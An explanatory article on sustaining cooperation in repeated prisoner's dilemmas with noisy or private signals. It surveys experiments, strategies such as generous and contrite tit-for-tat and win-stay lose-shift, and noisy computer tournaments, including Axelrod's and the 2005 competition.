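# Cooperation under imperfect monitoring and noisy signals of rivals' behavior

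## Repeated games, noisy signals and the strategies people use in them

Cooperation under imperfect monitoring is the problem of maintaining a mutually beneficial arrangement when each side has only unreliable evidence of what the other is doing. For example, two rival AI developers might each announce a halt to the training of their most capable models. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by training in secret while the other pauses. Neither can look inside the other's data centers, so they have to rely on indirect evidence such as electricity use, chip orders and remarks from former staff. This evidence may make an honest developer look guilty or a cheating one look innocent, so each has to decide how much bad evidence to tolerate before it resumes training. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, at first for price-fixing firms and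 later in laboratory experiments.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The usual model of this conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs below come from a Harvard experiment described in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012). Each cell gives the row player's points first.

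| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **Defect** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating here means giving up 2 points so that the other player receives 8. Defection earns 8 points instead of 6 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −2 against a defector. Because it is 2 points better whatever the other player does, game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Two players who both follow this reasoning earn nothing, although each would earn 6 points if both cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn each of them an average of only 3 points a round.

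Repetition changes the calculation because a player can make tomorrow's move depend on what happened today. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows, and suppose the other player uses a strategy called grim, cooperating until the first observed defection and then defecting for ever. A player who always cooperates against grim expects 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects at once gets 8 points and nothing afterwards. Always cooperating yields at least as much when 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, or δ ≥ 1/4. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the reward for joint cooperation and P the payoff when both defect. Fudenberg and colleagues chose a δ of 7/8, at which a player facing grim expects 48 points from always cooperating and 8 from defecting at once.

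A long future makes cooperation possible but not certain. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium of every repeated prisoner's dilemma, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If each expects the other always to defect, the best reply is always to defect. When the players are patient enough, a great many other outcomes are equilibria too. Theory alone does not predict which one people will reach, which is the main reason for running experiments.

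Experimenters can't run a game forever, so since the late 1970s they have imitated an indefinite future by continuing the game after each round with a probability δ that the players know. With δ at 7/8, a game lasts eight rounds on average, and a pair that has already played twenty can still expect eight more. Players therefore never know in advance which round will be the last. If they did, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Subjects seem to understand the arrangement fairly well. In one check reported in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), subjects' guesses averaged 1.96 and 3.81 rounds for games whose true average lengths were 2 and 4. When a game ends, each subject starts another with a new partner, which gives people a chance to learn.

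### Kinds of noise and kinds of monitoring

So far each player has seen exactly what the other did. Noise can affect either the move itself or the report of it. With action noise, a player sometimes makes the opposite of the intended move. For example, a tenant who orders the rent transfer on time but mistypes the account number has not paid. With observation noise, the player makes the intended move but the report of it is sometimes wrong, as when the rent arrives and the landlord's bookkeeper marks it as missing. In both cases the landlord sees an unpaid bill.

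Fudenberg and colleagues used action noise. In their main conditions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8 and told players when it had reversed their own move, but never when it had reversed their partner's. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) used observation noise, with a signal that matched the partner's true choice 90% of the time. Subjects' earnings depended on their own choice and the signal they received, so they could not infer their partner's true choice from their earnings. Players who know that their own move was reversed can expect retaliation and accept it, whereas players whose move was misreported may not know that their partner has a reason to retaliate.

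What players know about each other's information depends on who sees the signals. Under perfect monitoring, every player sees exactly what every other player did, as two gas stations on opposite corners see each other's posted prices. Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal and know that they all see it. Two growers who have agreed to hold back part of their crop and can observe only the market price are in this position. A low price may mean that one of them sold more than agreed or that demand was weak, but each knows that the other has seen it too. Under private monitoring, each player receives a noisy signal of the other's move that the other cannot see. Dal Bó and Fréchette take their example from the economist George Stigler, who in 1964 described firms that post prices openly but can still grant secret discounts. Each firm has only its own sales to judge by.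 After a bad month, it does not know whether a rival undercut it or what sort of month the rival had. If it retaliates, the rival may mistake the retaliation for an unprovoked attack.

The type of noise and the type of monitoring can vary independently. The Harvard experiment combined action noise with public monitoring, since both players saw the moves as the computer had carried them out. Aoyagi and colleagues tested the same observation noise under both public and private monitoring.

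Two probabilities describe the quality of a signal. The false alarm probability is the chance of a bad signal about a player who cooperated, and the detection rate is the chance of a bad signal about a player who defected. They are 1/8 and 7/8 in the Harvard design, if defection means intended defection, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the design of Aoyagi and colleagues. Each experiment sets both with a single error probability, which is convenient and somewhat artificial. Real inspectors can set them separately because they choose how much evidence counts as an alarm. In 1977 an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, numerical goals that included both probabilities. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes these goals as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Even a modest false alarm probability adds up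 over repeated rounds. At 1/8 per round, a player who tries to cooperate in each of eight rounds has about a 66 percent chance of producing at least one bad signal.

### Strategies, leniency and forgiveness

A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every history a player might have seen. The table defines the strategies that matter most here. Its last column shows the moves each one prescribes over seven rounds against a partner who appears to play C, D, C, D, D, C, C, where C is cooperation and D is defection.

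| Strategy | Rule | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C C |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last observed move | C C D C D D C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Cooperate unless the other player appears to have defected in both of the last two rounds | C C C C C D C |
| Grim | Cooperate until the first observed defection, then defect for ever | C C D D D D D |
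| Grim-2 | Cooperate until two consecutive rounds each contain a defection, then defect for ever | C C C C C D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate first, then cooperate only if both players made the same move in the last round | C C D D C D D |

Under win-stay lose-shift, a player who has just earned 6 or 8 points repeats the last move, and one who has just earned 0 or −2 switches. The literature also includes variants of grim and tit-for-tat. Grim-3 and tit-for-three-tats punish only after three bad rounds in a row. Two-tits-for-two-tats answers two consecutive defections with two of its own. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with some fixed probability after a defection, whereas plain tit-for-tat always punishes. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then follows tit-for-tat.

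Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish lenient strategies, which do not punish the first bad signal, from forgiving strategies, which return to cooperation after punishing. Grim-2 is lenient but not forgiving. In the table, it does not punish the single defection in round 2, but after the defections in rounds 4 and 5 it never cooperates again. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, since it punishes the round 2 defection in round 3 and cooperates again in round 4. Tit-for-two-tats is both, and grim is neither. Leniency reduces the number of punishments that false alarms trigger, while forgiveness limits how long each punishment lasts.

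Neither property matters much under perfect monitoring. If two grim players see each other's moves without error, neither ever observes a defection, so their threat of endless punishment doesn't reduce their earnings. Under imperfect monitoring, as Aoyagi and colleagues point out, bad signals occur even when both players cooperate, so more severe punishment reduces what cooperators earn.

### How people play when they can see everything

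Games without noise provide a benchmark for measuring the effects of noise. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data of 15 papers on prisoner's dilemmas that were either repeated with perfect monitoring or played for a single round, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Papers they co-authored supplied 73 percent of those subjects, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

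People cooperate more when the future matters more, and this effect grows with experience. For one fixed set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how much first-round cooperation rises when δ goes from about 0.1 to about 0.9. The increase was roughly 13 percentage points in a subject's first repeated game, 39 points in the seventh and 61 points in the fifteenth. Cooperation also depends on whether an equilibrium can support it. In the seventh game, 49 percent of subjects opened with cooperation where an equilibrium could support it, and 14 percent did where none could. In the first game the figures were 51 and 34 percent, so most of the change came from people who gave up on cooperation where no equilibrium could support it. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), which describes an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, reported the same decline.

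Still, 49 percent is far from universal cooperation. The grim calculation assumes that a player knows what the partner will do, but real players have to guess. The threshold of 1/4 leaves out the 2 points that a player loses, in the payoff table above, by cooperating with a habitual defector. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim or always defect, playing grim is the better choice only if δ is at least 0.4. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when it passes this test. Risk dominance separates experiments with more cooperation from those with less somewhat better than the equilibrium condition does. By the fifteenth game, 63 percent opened with cooperation where it was risk dominant, compared with 20 percent where it was not.

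Even so, cooperation stayed low in some experiments that passed the test. It became common only where it was worth trying even for a player with very little trust in the other. With the payoff table above and δ at 7/8, cooperation is worth trying if a player believes there is at least a 1 in 21 chance of facing grim. Without noise, 86 percent of subjects opened with cooperation in their seventh game. In a game at the other extreme, with δ at 3/4, a betrayed cooperator loses eight times what joint cooperation would have gained. Hardly anyone tried to cooperate in that game, although cooperation can be an equilibrium there.

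Personal traits explain little of the variation in how much people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that risk aversion, gender and altruism had no robust link to cooperation where an equilibrium could support it. In a survey they cite, most players said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run.

Identifying the strategies people use is harder than counting cooperative moves. If two players cooperate from start to finish, nobody observes how either would have answered a defection, so grim looks the same as always cooperate. Researchers therefore list candidate strategies and estimate which mixture of them, allowing for mistakes, best fits all the choices. A few have asked subjects to state their strategies. The results agree reasonably well. Always defect, grim and tit-for-tat together made up the majority of strategies in 15 of 17 experimental conditions, and at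 least 70 percent in 11 of them. Win-stay lose-shift, which had done well in computer simulations, was never common.

Yves Breitmoser read the same kind of data differently in 2015, arguing that most experienced subjects randomize after the first round, using strategies he called semi-grim. After a round in which exactly one player defected, a semi-grim player cooperates with the same probability whichever player it was. *Playing Against the Machine* accepts that such strategies describe behavior well under perfect monitoring. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five fixed strategies (always cooperate, always defect, grim, tit-for-tat and its suspicious variant) reproduce every choice, with no allowance for error, in 84 percent of play once subjects have played four games, counting only games of more than one round. The figure is 79 percent for games of more than two rounds. This makes simple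 rules the more natural starting point, but many of those games were short and gave players few chances to depart from a simple rule, so the figures do not establish what people would do after a long and mixed history. A player who can see every move has little need for leniency, and none of the three common strategies is lenient.

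## How one mistaken signal breaks strict reciprocity, and how strategies repair it

Noise makes tit-for-tat fragile because a single error is enough to disrupt cooperation. In the table, A and B both play tit-for-tat, and an asterisk marks a move that noise has reversed.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D* | C | D | D* | D | D |
| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | D |

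In round 4, B copies A's accidental defection, while A cooperates because B cooperated the round before. In round 5 they swap roles. Without another error they would alternate like this forever, each earning 8 points in one round and −2 in the next, an average of 3 instead of the 6 they would earn by both cooperating. But A makes a second error in round 6 and defects while B is retaliating, so each copies the other's defection from then on. If B had made the error in round 6 instead, both would have cooperated and continued to do so. A second error is therefore as likely to restore cooperation as to cause mutual defection.

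### How far cooperation falls

Let e be the probability that noise reverses a move and cₜ the probability that a player cooperates in round t. Both players intend to cooperate in round 1, so c₁ = 1 − e. After that, a tit-for-tat player cooperates if the partner has just cooperated and no error occurs, or if the partner has just defected and an error does occur:

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)cₜ + e(1 − cₜ) = e + (1 − 2e)cₜ

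Subtracting one half from both sides gives cₜ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(cₜ − ½). The distance from one half therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e every round. It starts at ½(1 − 2e), so

cₜ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ)/2

At an error rate of 1/8, the probability of cooperation is 88 percent in round 1, 66 percent in round 4 and 55 percent in round 8. At an error rate of 1 percent, it is 93 percent in round 8 and takes about 114 rounds to fall to 55 percent. A lower error rate slows the decline, but the probability still approaches 50 percent. Observation noise produces the same decline one round later, because players have no earlier move to misread in round 1.

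Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, obtains the same long-run level from a general model of players who respond only to the partner's last move. He shows that the two players' moves in any one round are independent. For two tit-for-tat players, this is because A's move depends on A's error in that round, B's error in the round before, A's in the round before that, and so on, while B's move depends on all the other errors. Since the moves are independent and each player eventually cooperates half the time, the four outcomes become equally likely. With the Harvard payoffs, each player averages (6 − 2 + 8 + 0)/4 = 3 points a round.

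Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) had already found that, in long games, tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. In the Harvard game, with δ at 7/8 and an error rate of 1/8, Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that two tit-for-tat players expect 30.55 points, compared with 48 without noise. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since even two players who always intend to cooperate would expect only 42.

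Assuming symmetric errors makes tit-for-tat look better than it should. Sigmund points out that a person who means to help may turn out to have no money, but hardly anyone helps by accident. If only cooperative moves can fail, no error can return a pair from mutual defection to cooperation. The probability of cooperation in round t is then (1 − e)ᵗ, where e is the error rate, and it tends to zero as t grows. At an error rate of 1/8, it is 34 percent in round 8.

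Retaliating against a tit-for-tat partner, as tit-for-tat requires, also lowers a player's own expected payoff. In the Harvard game, cooperating with such a partner gives up 2 points now but raises the chance that the partner cooperates next round from 1/8 to 7/8. That increase is worth 7/8 × 3/4 × 8 = 5.25 points. The calculation is the same whatever the partner has just done, so if cooperating is better after a cooperative move, it is also better after a defection. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that under noise tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium at any error rate.

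Two grim players do worse. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues analyze, a defection by either player triggers the punishment, so after A's slip in round 3 both defect from round 4 on. At an error rate of 1/8, a pair has only a 12 percent chance of getting through eight rounds without any defection, and each player expects 19.63 points. Grim protects its user better against a partner who always defects. A grim player expects 4.34 points against such a partner and a tit-for-tat player 3.19, because noise occasionally makes the defector cooperate and tit-for-tat then cooperates in return. Defecting from the start would yield 6 points.

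### Forgiving some defections at random

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) lists three ways of coping with noise: making a reciprocating strategy generous, making it contrite, or switching to win-stay lose-shift. In generous tit-for-tat, the standard example of generosity, a player forgives a defection with a fixed probability g.

After an isolated error, each further retaliation occurs with probability 1 − g, so an average of (1 − g)/g retaliations follow, or two when g is 1/3. With this g and an error rate of 1/8, a pair settles at 75 percent cooperation, compared with 50 percent under strict reciprocity. Even unconditional cooperators would reach only 87.5 percent at that error rate. At an error rate of 1 percent, the pair with this g settles at 97 percent.

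A more generous player ends feuds sooner but gives the partner less reason to cooperate. To find the limit, let S be the payoff for cooperating with a defector, with T, R and P as before, and take a long game in which errors are rare. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R at first. In the next round this partner meets retaliation with probability 1 − g and loses R − S. The defection does not pay as long as

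T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

A partner who always defects earns T after each act of forgiveness and P otherwise. That is no better than joint cooperation as long as

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

The highest safe value of g is the smaller of the two:

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Molander showed in 1985 that a player could add some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund developed the idea in 1992. With the payoffs used in much of the literature (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the two expressions are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player can safely forgive one defection in three. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) accordingly describes generous tit-for-tat as reciprocating only two-thirds of defections.

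With the Harvard payoffs, both expressions equal 3/4. At that value a permanent defector earns 6 points a round, the same as a cooperator, while the generous player loses 1.5. Because the partner loses nothing by defecting, a cautious player would stay below this limit. Frequent errors and a short future lower the limit further. In the Harvard game, forgiveness reduces the 5.25 points that cooperation earns from a tit-for-tat partner to 5.25(1 − g), which covers the 2 points given up by cooperating only if g is at most about 0.62.

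### Waiting for a second defection

Tit-for-two-tats needs no random device, which is an advantage if the strategy is to become a public rule. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) observes that random forgiveness is not a popular idea in public policy. If both players use tit-for-two-tats, B keeps cooperating after A's slip in round 3, and the pair's only loss is from the slip itself.

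Two slips in a row by the same player do provoke retaliation. At an error rate of 1/8, the chance that noise reverses both of a cooperator's next two moves is 1/64. If A slips in rounds 3 and 4, B defects in round 5, but A has seen only one defection and keeps cooperating. Since A's last two moves are then a defection and a cooperation, B returns to cooperation in round 6. The pair recovers after one retaliation unless there are more errors.

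Against a permanent defector, a player using tit-for-two-tats loses 2 points in each of the first two rounds, while a tit-for-tat player loses 2 points only in the first. The greater weakness of tit-for-two-tats is its predictability, because a partner can defect every other round without ever triggering a response.

### Accepting punishment for one's own error

Generosity and leniency rely on the injured player to hold back. In contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, the player who made the error accepts retaliation without retaliating in turn. Both players keep track of who is in good standing. Each starts in good standing, loses it by defecting without justification, and regains it by cooperating. A defection is justified only if the player was in good standing and the partner was not, and a contrite player defects only in that case.

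A's slip in round 3 puts A in bad standing. In round 4, A cooperates and B defects with justification. Both are then in good standing, and they cooperate from round 5 on. A earns 8 and then −2, while B earns −2 and then 8, so the retaliation compensates B for the injury. Each earns 6 points over the two rounds instead of 12.

Contrite tit-for-tat loses no more to a permanent defector than tit-for-tat does, since the defector never regains good standing. Sugden showed that it is also stable when mistaken moves are rare but possible, because anyone who departs from the rule against a contrite player does worse than by following it. This stability does not guarantee that a population will reach cooperation. Robert Boyd noted in 1989 that noise allows cooperative strategies to be evolutionarily stable, but uncooperative ones are also stable in his framework.

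Players need to remember only their current standings, but Sigmund observes that no rule based on a fixed number of past rounds can reproduce the strategy. After a long enough run of mutual defection, someone who can see only those rounds can't tell which player, if either, was in the right when the run began.

### Win-stay lose-shift

Two win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. A's slip in round 3 earns A 8 points, so A defects again. B earns −2 and switches to defection. Both earn nothing in round 4, so both switch, and they cooperate again in round 5. Nowak and Sigmund brought the strategy to wide attention in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), where they report its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

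The round of mutual defection discourages deliberate cheating only if cooperation is valuable enough. A cheat gets T and then P instead of R twice, so in a long game the strategy needs 2R > T + P. The Harvard payoffs satisfy this condition, since 2R is 12 and T + P is 8. With an error rate of 1/8 and δ at 7/8, Fudenberg and colleagues find that two win-stay lose-shift players expect 35.11 points each, and that a player who defects when the rule calls for cooperation expects slightly less, 34.39. In their three treatments with smaller benefits from cooperation, the strategy is not an equilibrium.

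Win-stay lose-shift performs badly against a permanent defector. Its user alternates between cooperating, which earns −2, and defecting, which earns 0 and also counts as a failure, for an average loss of 1 point a round. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators. If its user defects against one by accident, the user earns 8 and keeps defecting until another error occurs.

### Whether the partner follows the same rule

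In all these recoveries both players use the same strategy, and some work only in that case. One generous or lenient player can end a feud with a tit-for-tat partner by cooperating once, since the partner will copy the move. Contrition works with such a partner only when the contrite player made the error. If the tit-for-tat player errs, the contrite player justifiably retaliates, the tit-for-tat player copies the retaliation, and the feud continues. Win-stay lose-shift does not help against tit-for-tat. By Sigmund's calculations, the pair averages 3 points a round with the Harvard payoffs, even if errors are rare.

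Two strategies that each correct errors when paired with themselves can also fail to correct them when paired with each other. For a contrite player paired with a win-stay lose-shift player, the formula of Boerlijst and colleagues gives about 3.3 points a round, only slightly more than tit-for-tat players earn against each other. Each player therefore has to know how the other tries to restore cooperation, not just that it is willing to. This fits Wu and Axelrod's finding that generosity does well against players who have not adapted to noise and contrition does well against those who have.

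### Errors that only one side can see

Contrition works only if players know when they are at fault. Players in the Harvard experiment had this information because they learned when their own moves had been reversed. Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out that observation noise is harder to deal with because it can leave partners with different beliefs about what happened.

Now suppose A and B are both contrite and both cooperate in round 3, but A's private signal wrongly reports a defection by B. A retaliates in round 4, believing this to be justified, but B sees the defection as unprovoked. In round 5 A cooperates, considering the matter closed, while B retaliates. A sees this as a second offense and retaliates again in round 6. They now take turns defecting, just as two tit-for-tat players would, and neither feels contrite because each believes that all its own defections were justified.

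The conflicting records cause the difficulty more than the false report does. If both players had seen the same false signal against B, they could have based their standing on that signal. B would have expected retaliation and could have accepted it despite being innocent.

The other repairs do not depend on the players agreeing about who was at fault. Under generous tit-for-tat, A may forgive the imagined defection, and if A retaliates, B may forgive that. Under tit-for-two-tats, a single misreading changes nothing. Under win-stay lose-shift, A defects in round 4, both defect in round 5 and both cooperate in round 6. Boerlijst and colleagues note that win-stay lose-shift also recovers from a player's mistake about its own move. They also describe prudent Pavlov, which replaces the rules of standing with simpler ones and withstands both action noise and observation noise.

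The table compares pairs in which both players use the same strategy, with the Harvard payoffs and no further errors. The second and third columns give the pair's combined losses, and a pair earns 12 points a round when both cooperate. The fourth column, assuming no noise, gives one player's losses to a partner who always defects.

| Strategy | Pair's loss after one accidental defection | Pair's loss after one private misreading | Player's loss to a permanent defector | Must players know of their own errors to recover? |
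|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 6 every round | 6 every round | 2 in all | Does not recover |
| Grim | 6, then 12 every round | 6, then 12 every round | 2 in all | Does not recover |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 18 on average | 12 on average | About 0.7 a round | No |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 6 | 0 | 4 in all | No |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 12 | 6 every round | 2 in all | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 18 | 18 | 1 a round on average | No |

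## Computer tournaments with noise

A strategy that recovers well from errors against one partner may do badly against others. Researchers have used computer tournaments to compare strategies across many opponents. In a round-robin tournament, every entry plays a repeated game against every other entry and usually a copy of itself. The entry with the highest average score wins.

A tournament's result depends on which strategies enter. Suppose always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat play 200-round games without noise, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Always defect wins with 1,404 points, 1,000 of them from its game with always cooperate, and tit-for-tat comes second with 1,399. If grim also enters, it ties with tit-for-tat for first at 1,999 points, and always defect drops to last with 1,608.

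The criterion for winning matters too. Without noise, tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a game, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 176 strategies in which always defect outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents. None of the 15 strategies that outscored the most opponents was among the 15 with the highest scores. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, concluded that tit-for-tat's success depends on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoffs.

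### Axelrod's entries, without noise and with it

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the two best-known tournaments in 1980. Tit-for-tat won both, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code of the 63 programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. The field suited tit-for-tat because its programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves, and many of their designers, who knew the first result, had built them to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate with it.

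Tit-for-tat had mixed results in early tournaments with noise. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, report that it still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with 1 percent observation noise. Donninger (1986), in *Is it Always Efficient to be Nice?*, reran Axelrod's second tournament with 10 percent noise, and tit-for-tat finished sixth of 21. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, held a new noisy tournament, which had 13 strategies by Harper and colleagues' count. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective strategies were generally generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

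Axelrod's *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (1993) describes software that runs all 63 of the old programs with an adjustable amount of noise. The entrants expected no errors, so their programs form the kind of field in which Wu and Axelrod found generosity effective.

In the 2025 rerun by Knight and colleagues, adding 1 percent action noise lowered average cooperation from 75 to 65 percent and moved tit-for-tat down to 28th place. The new winner, a program with the file name k65r, had finished 47th in 1980. It cooperated in 61 percent of its moves, compared with 70 percent for tit-for-tat, and programs that cooperated less than their opponents generally did better.

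This is the opposite of what Bendor and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if generosity helps only against opponents that return it. Danny Champion's entry shows how generosity can backfire. After round 25, it retaliated only if the opponent had just defected and had cooperated in fewer than 60 percent of rounds, and even then not every time. It came second in 1980. In the noiseless rerun, for which Knight and colleagues corrected a bug in its code, it came 12th, but with noise it came 44th. A likely reason is that noise caused accidental defections, and opponents like win-stay lose-shift keep defecting when an accidental defection goes unpunished.

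The rerun does not refute Wu and Axelrod, since generous tit-for-tat was not among the original entries. Knight and colleagues also caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would probably have included error correction if they had expected noise.

### The 2005 competition

In one event of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Competition, noise reversed each move with a probability of 10 percent. Thirty-six participants submitted 157 programs, and the organizer added eight standard ones, including tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and grim. In each of five runs, every pair played 200 rounds. Programs were not notified when noise had reversed their own moves, so contrition was of little use.

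The two programs with the highest scores, which averaged 433.8 and 414.1 points a game, each had help from 19 others entered by the same participant. The rules allowed 20 entries per participant, and three participants used all 20 as a team. Nineteen of a team's programs identified the twentieth by its opening moves and then cooperated while it defected. They defected against everyone else, which held down rivals' scores. Au and Nau's best entry, which had no such help, came third with 408.0. They calculate that the top two programs' teams averaged only 379.9 and 351.7 points per program, and that their own program would have won had the rules limited teams to ten programs.

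Tit-for-two-tats finished 30th with a score of 388.4, and tit-for-tat finished 33rd with 388.2. Leniency helped against the 105 programs that belonged to no team. In those matches, tit-for-two-tats and its opponent both cooperated in 55 percent of rounds, compared with 33 percent for tit-for-tat. But more than a third of the field were team programs, nearly all of which defected against outsiders. A lenient program loses more to such opponents, which probably explains why the two scores were so close.

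### Telling an accident from an intention

Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy, builds a model of its opponent and checks whether each surprising move fits a lasting change in the opponent's behavior, rather than using a fixed level of leniency.

1. The program starts with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. At first these describe a tit-for-tat player.
2. During play, the program replaces these assumptions with what it observes. If the opponent has answered the same outcome in the same way several times running (three in Au and Nau's illustration), the program records a firm rule. Where it has no firm rule, it estimates the probability of cooperation from past answers, giving recent ones more weight.
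3. When a move breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule but counts one violation. In the meantime it chooses its own moves as if the rule still held.
4. If the opponent follows the rule the next time the same situation arises, the program resets the count to zero and treats the earlier move as noise.
5. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the best entry, the program treats the violations as a real change in behavior. It starts learning new rules and relies on the old ones only until further moves contradict them.
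6. To choose a move, the program assumes that its current model will stay correct, calculates the expected points over the next 60 rounds, and makes the move that leads to the highest total.

Suppose an opponent has always cooperated after a round of joint cooperation, and then defects once. The program counts a violation and keeps cooperating. If the opponent cooperates after the next round of joint cooperation, the program disregards the violation. The program's last step always leads to cooperation when it models the opponent as a tit-for-tat player, whatever happened in the previous round, but usually leads to defection when the opponent does not reciprocate.

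The threshold has to be fairly high because errors can occur in several consecutive rounds. At an error rate of 10 percent, a 200-round game has an 84 percent chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds, a 16 percent chance of three in a row and a 1.8 percent chance of four. Waiting longer loses points when the opponent really has changed. Au and Nau accept this loss because, in their experience, cooperation is hard to restore once both players are defecting.

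Against programs outside the teams, the Derived Belief Strategy and its opponents both cooperated in 54 percent of rounds, almost as often as tit-for-two-tats and its opponents did. But it cooperated while its opponent defected in only 15 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent for both tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats. Under the competition's payoffs, its average score works out to about 2.46 points a round, compared with 2.34 for tit-for-two-tats and 2.26 for tit-for-tat.

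The noise check appears to account for much of this success. Au and Nau also entered a program that learned from the frequency of past moves and forgave some mutual defections but did not check for noise. It finished around 30th in three of the runs and around 70th in the other two. But the check requires an opponent with regular habits. If experienced human players randomize after the first round, as Breitmoser argues, the program would find few firm rules to test their moves against.

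### Larger fields and trained strategies

The largest recent tournaments use the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of more than 200 strategies. Harper and colleagues took 176 of them, reversed 5 percent of moves and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. The Derived Belief Strategy won 75 percent of the repetitions. Two strategies that the researchers had trained with noise, a small neural network and a 16-state machine, came next. To train them, the researchers kept the best performers in each generation, varied them at random and tested the results against the rest of the library. The Derived Belief Strategy did not win when the noise was 1 percent, but Harper and colleagues had left its setting for the expected amount of noise at the default.

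Generosity was less useful in this field. The researchers entered generous tit-for-tat with several levels of forgiveness, and no version reached the top 15. Spiteful tit-for-tat finished ninth. It plays tit-for-tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, then defects forever. At 5 percent noise, even a partner who always tries to cooperate has about a 38 percent chance of triggering this punishment within 200 rounds. The strategy presumably did well because the field contained enough exploiters that the points it saved against them outweighed the points it lost by ending cooperation with others.

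In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with a collection of 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of tournament. According to the 2020 preprint of the same title, they drew fields of random size, from 3 strategies to all 195. Each field played with and without noise, in games of fixed and of random length.

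Knight and colleagues report that successful strategies can be complicated and are a little envious, meaning that they care somewhat about scoring more than the opponent. They do not defect first if there is no noise or the game is long. They retaliate readily in short games and are generous in noisy ones. They also adjust to how cooperative the field is, and under noise it helps to cooperate slightly less than average. Being generous while cooperating less than average makes sense if the generosity is selective. Borufsen's program has rules for ending mutual defection and alternating retaliation, but every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated and switches to defection if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile.

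Knight and colleagues also entered the 63 original programs alongside the library's strategies in a field of 272. The table gives the ranks of five of them.

| Program | 1980, 63 entries | 63 entries, 1% noise | 272 entries, no noise | 272 entries, 1% noise | 272 entries, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 28 | 57 | 70 | 69 |
| Champion's | 2 | 44 | 85 | 126 | 156 |
| Borufsen's | 3 | Top 10 | 16 | 25 | 21 |
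| k80r | 36 | 3 | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| k65r | 47 | 1 | 28 | 5 | 18 |

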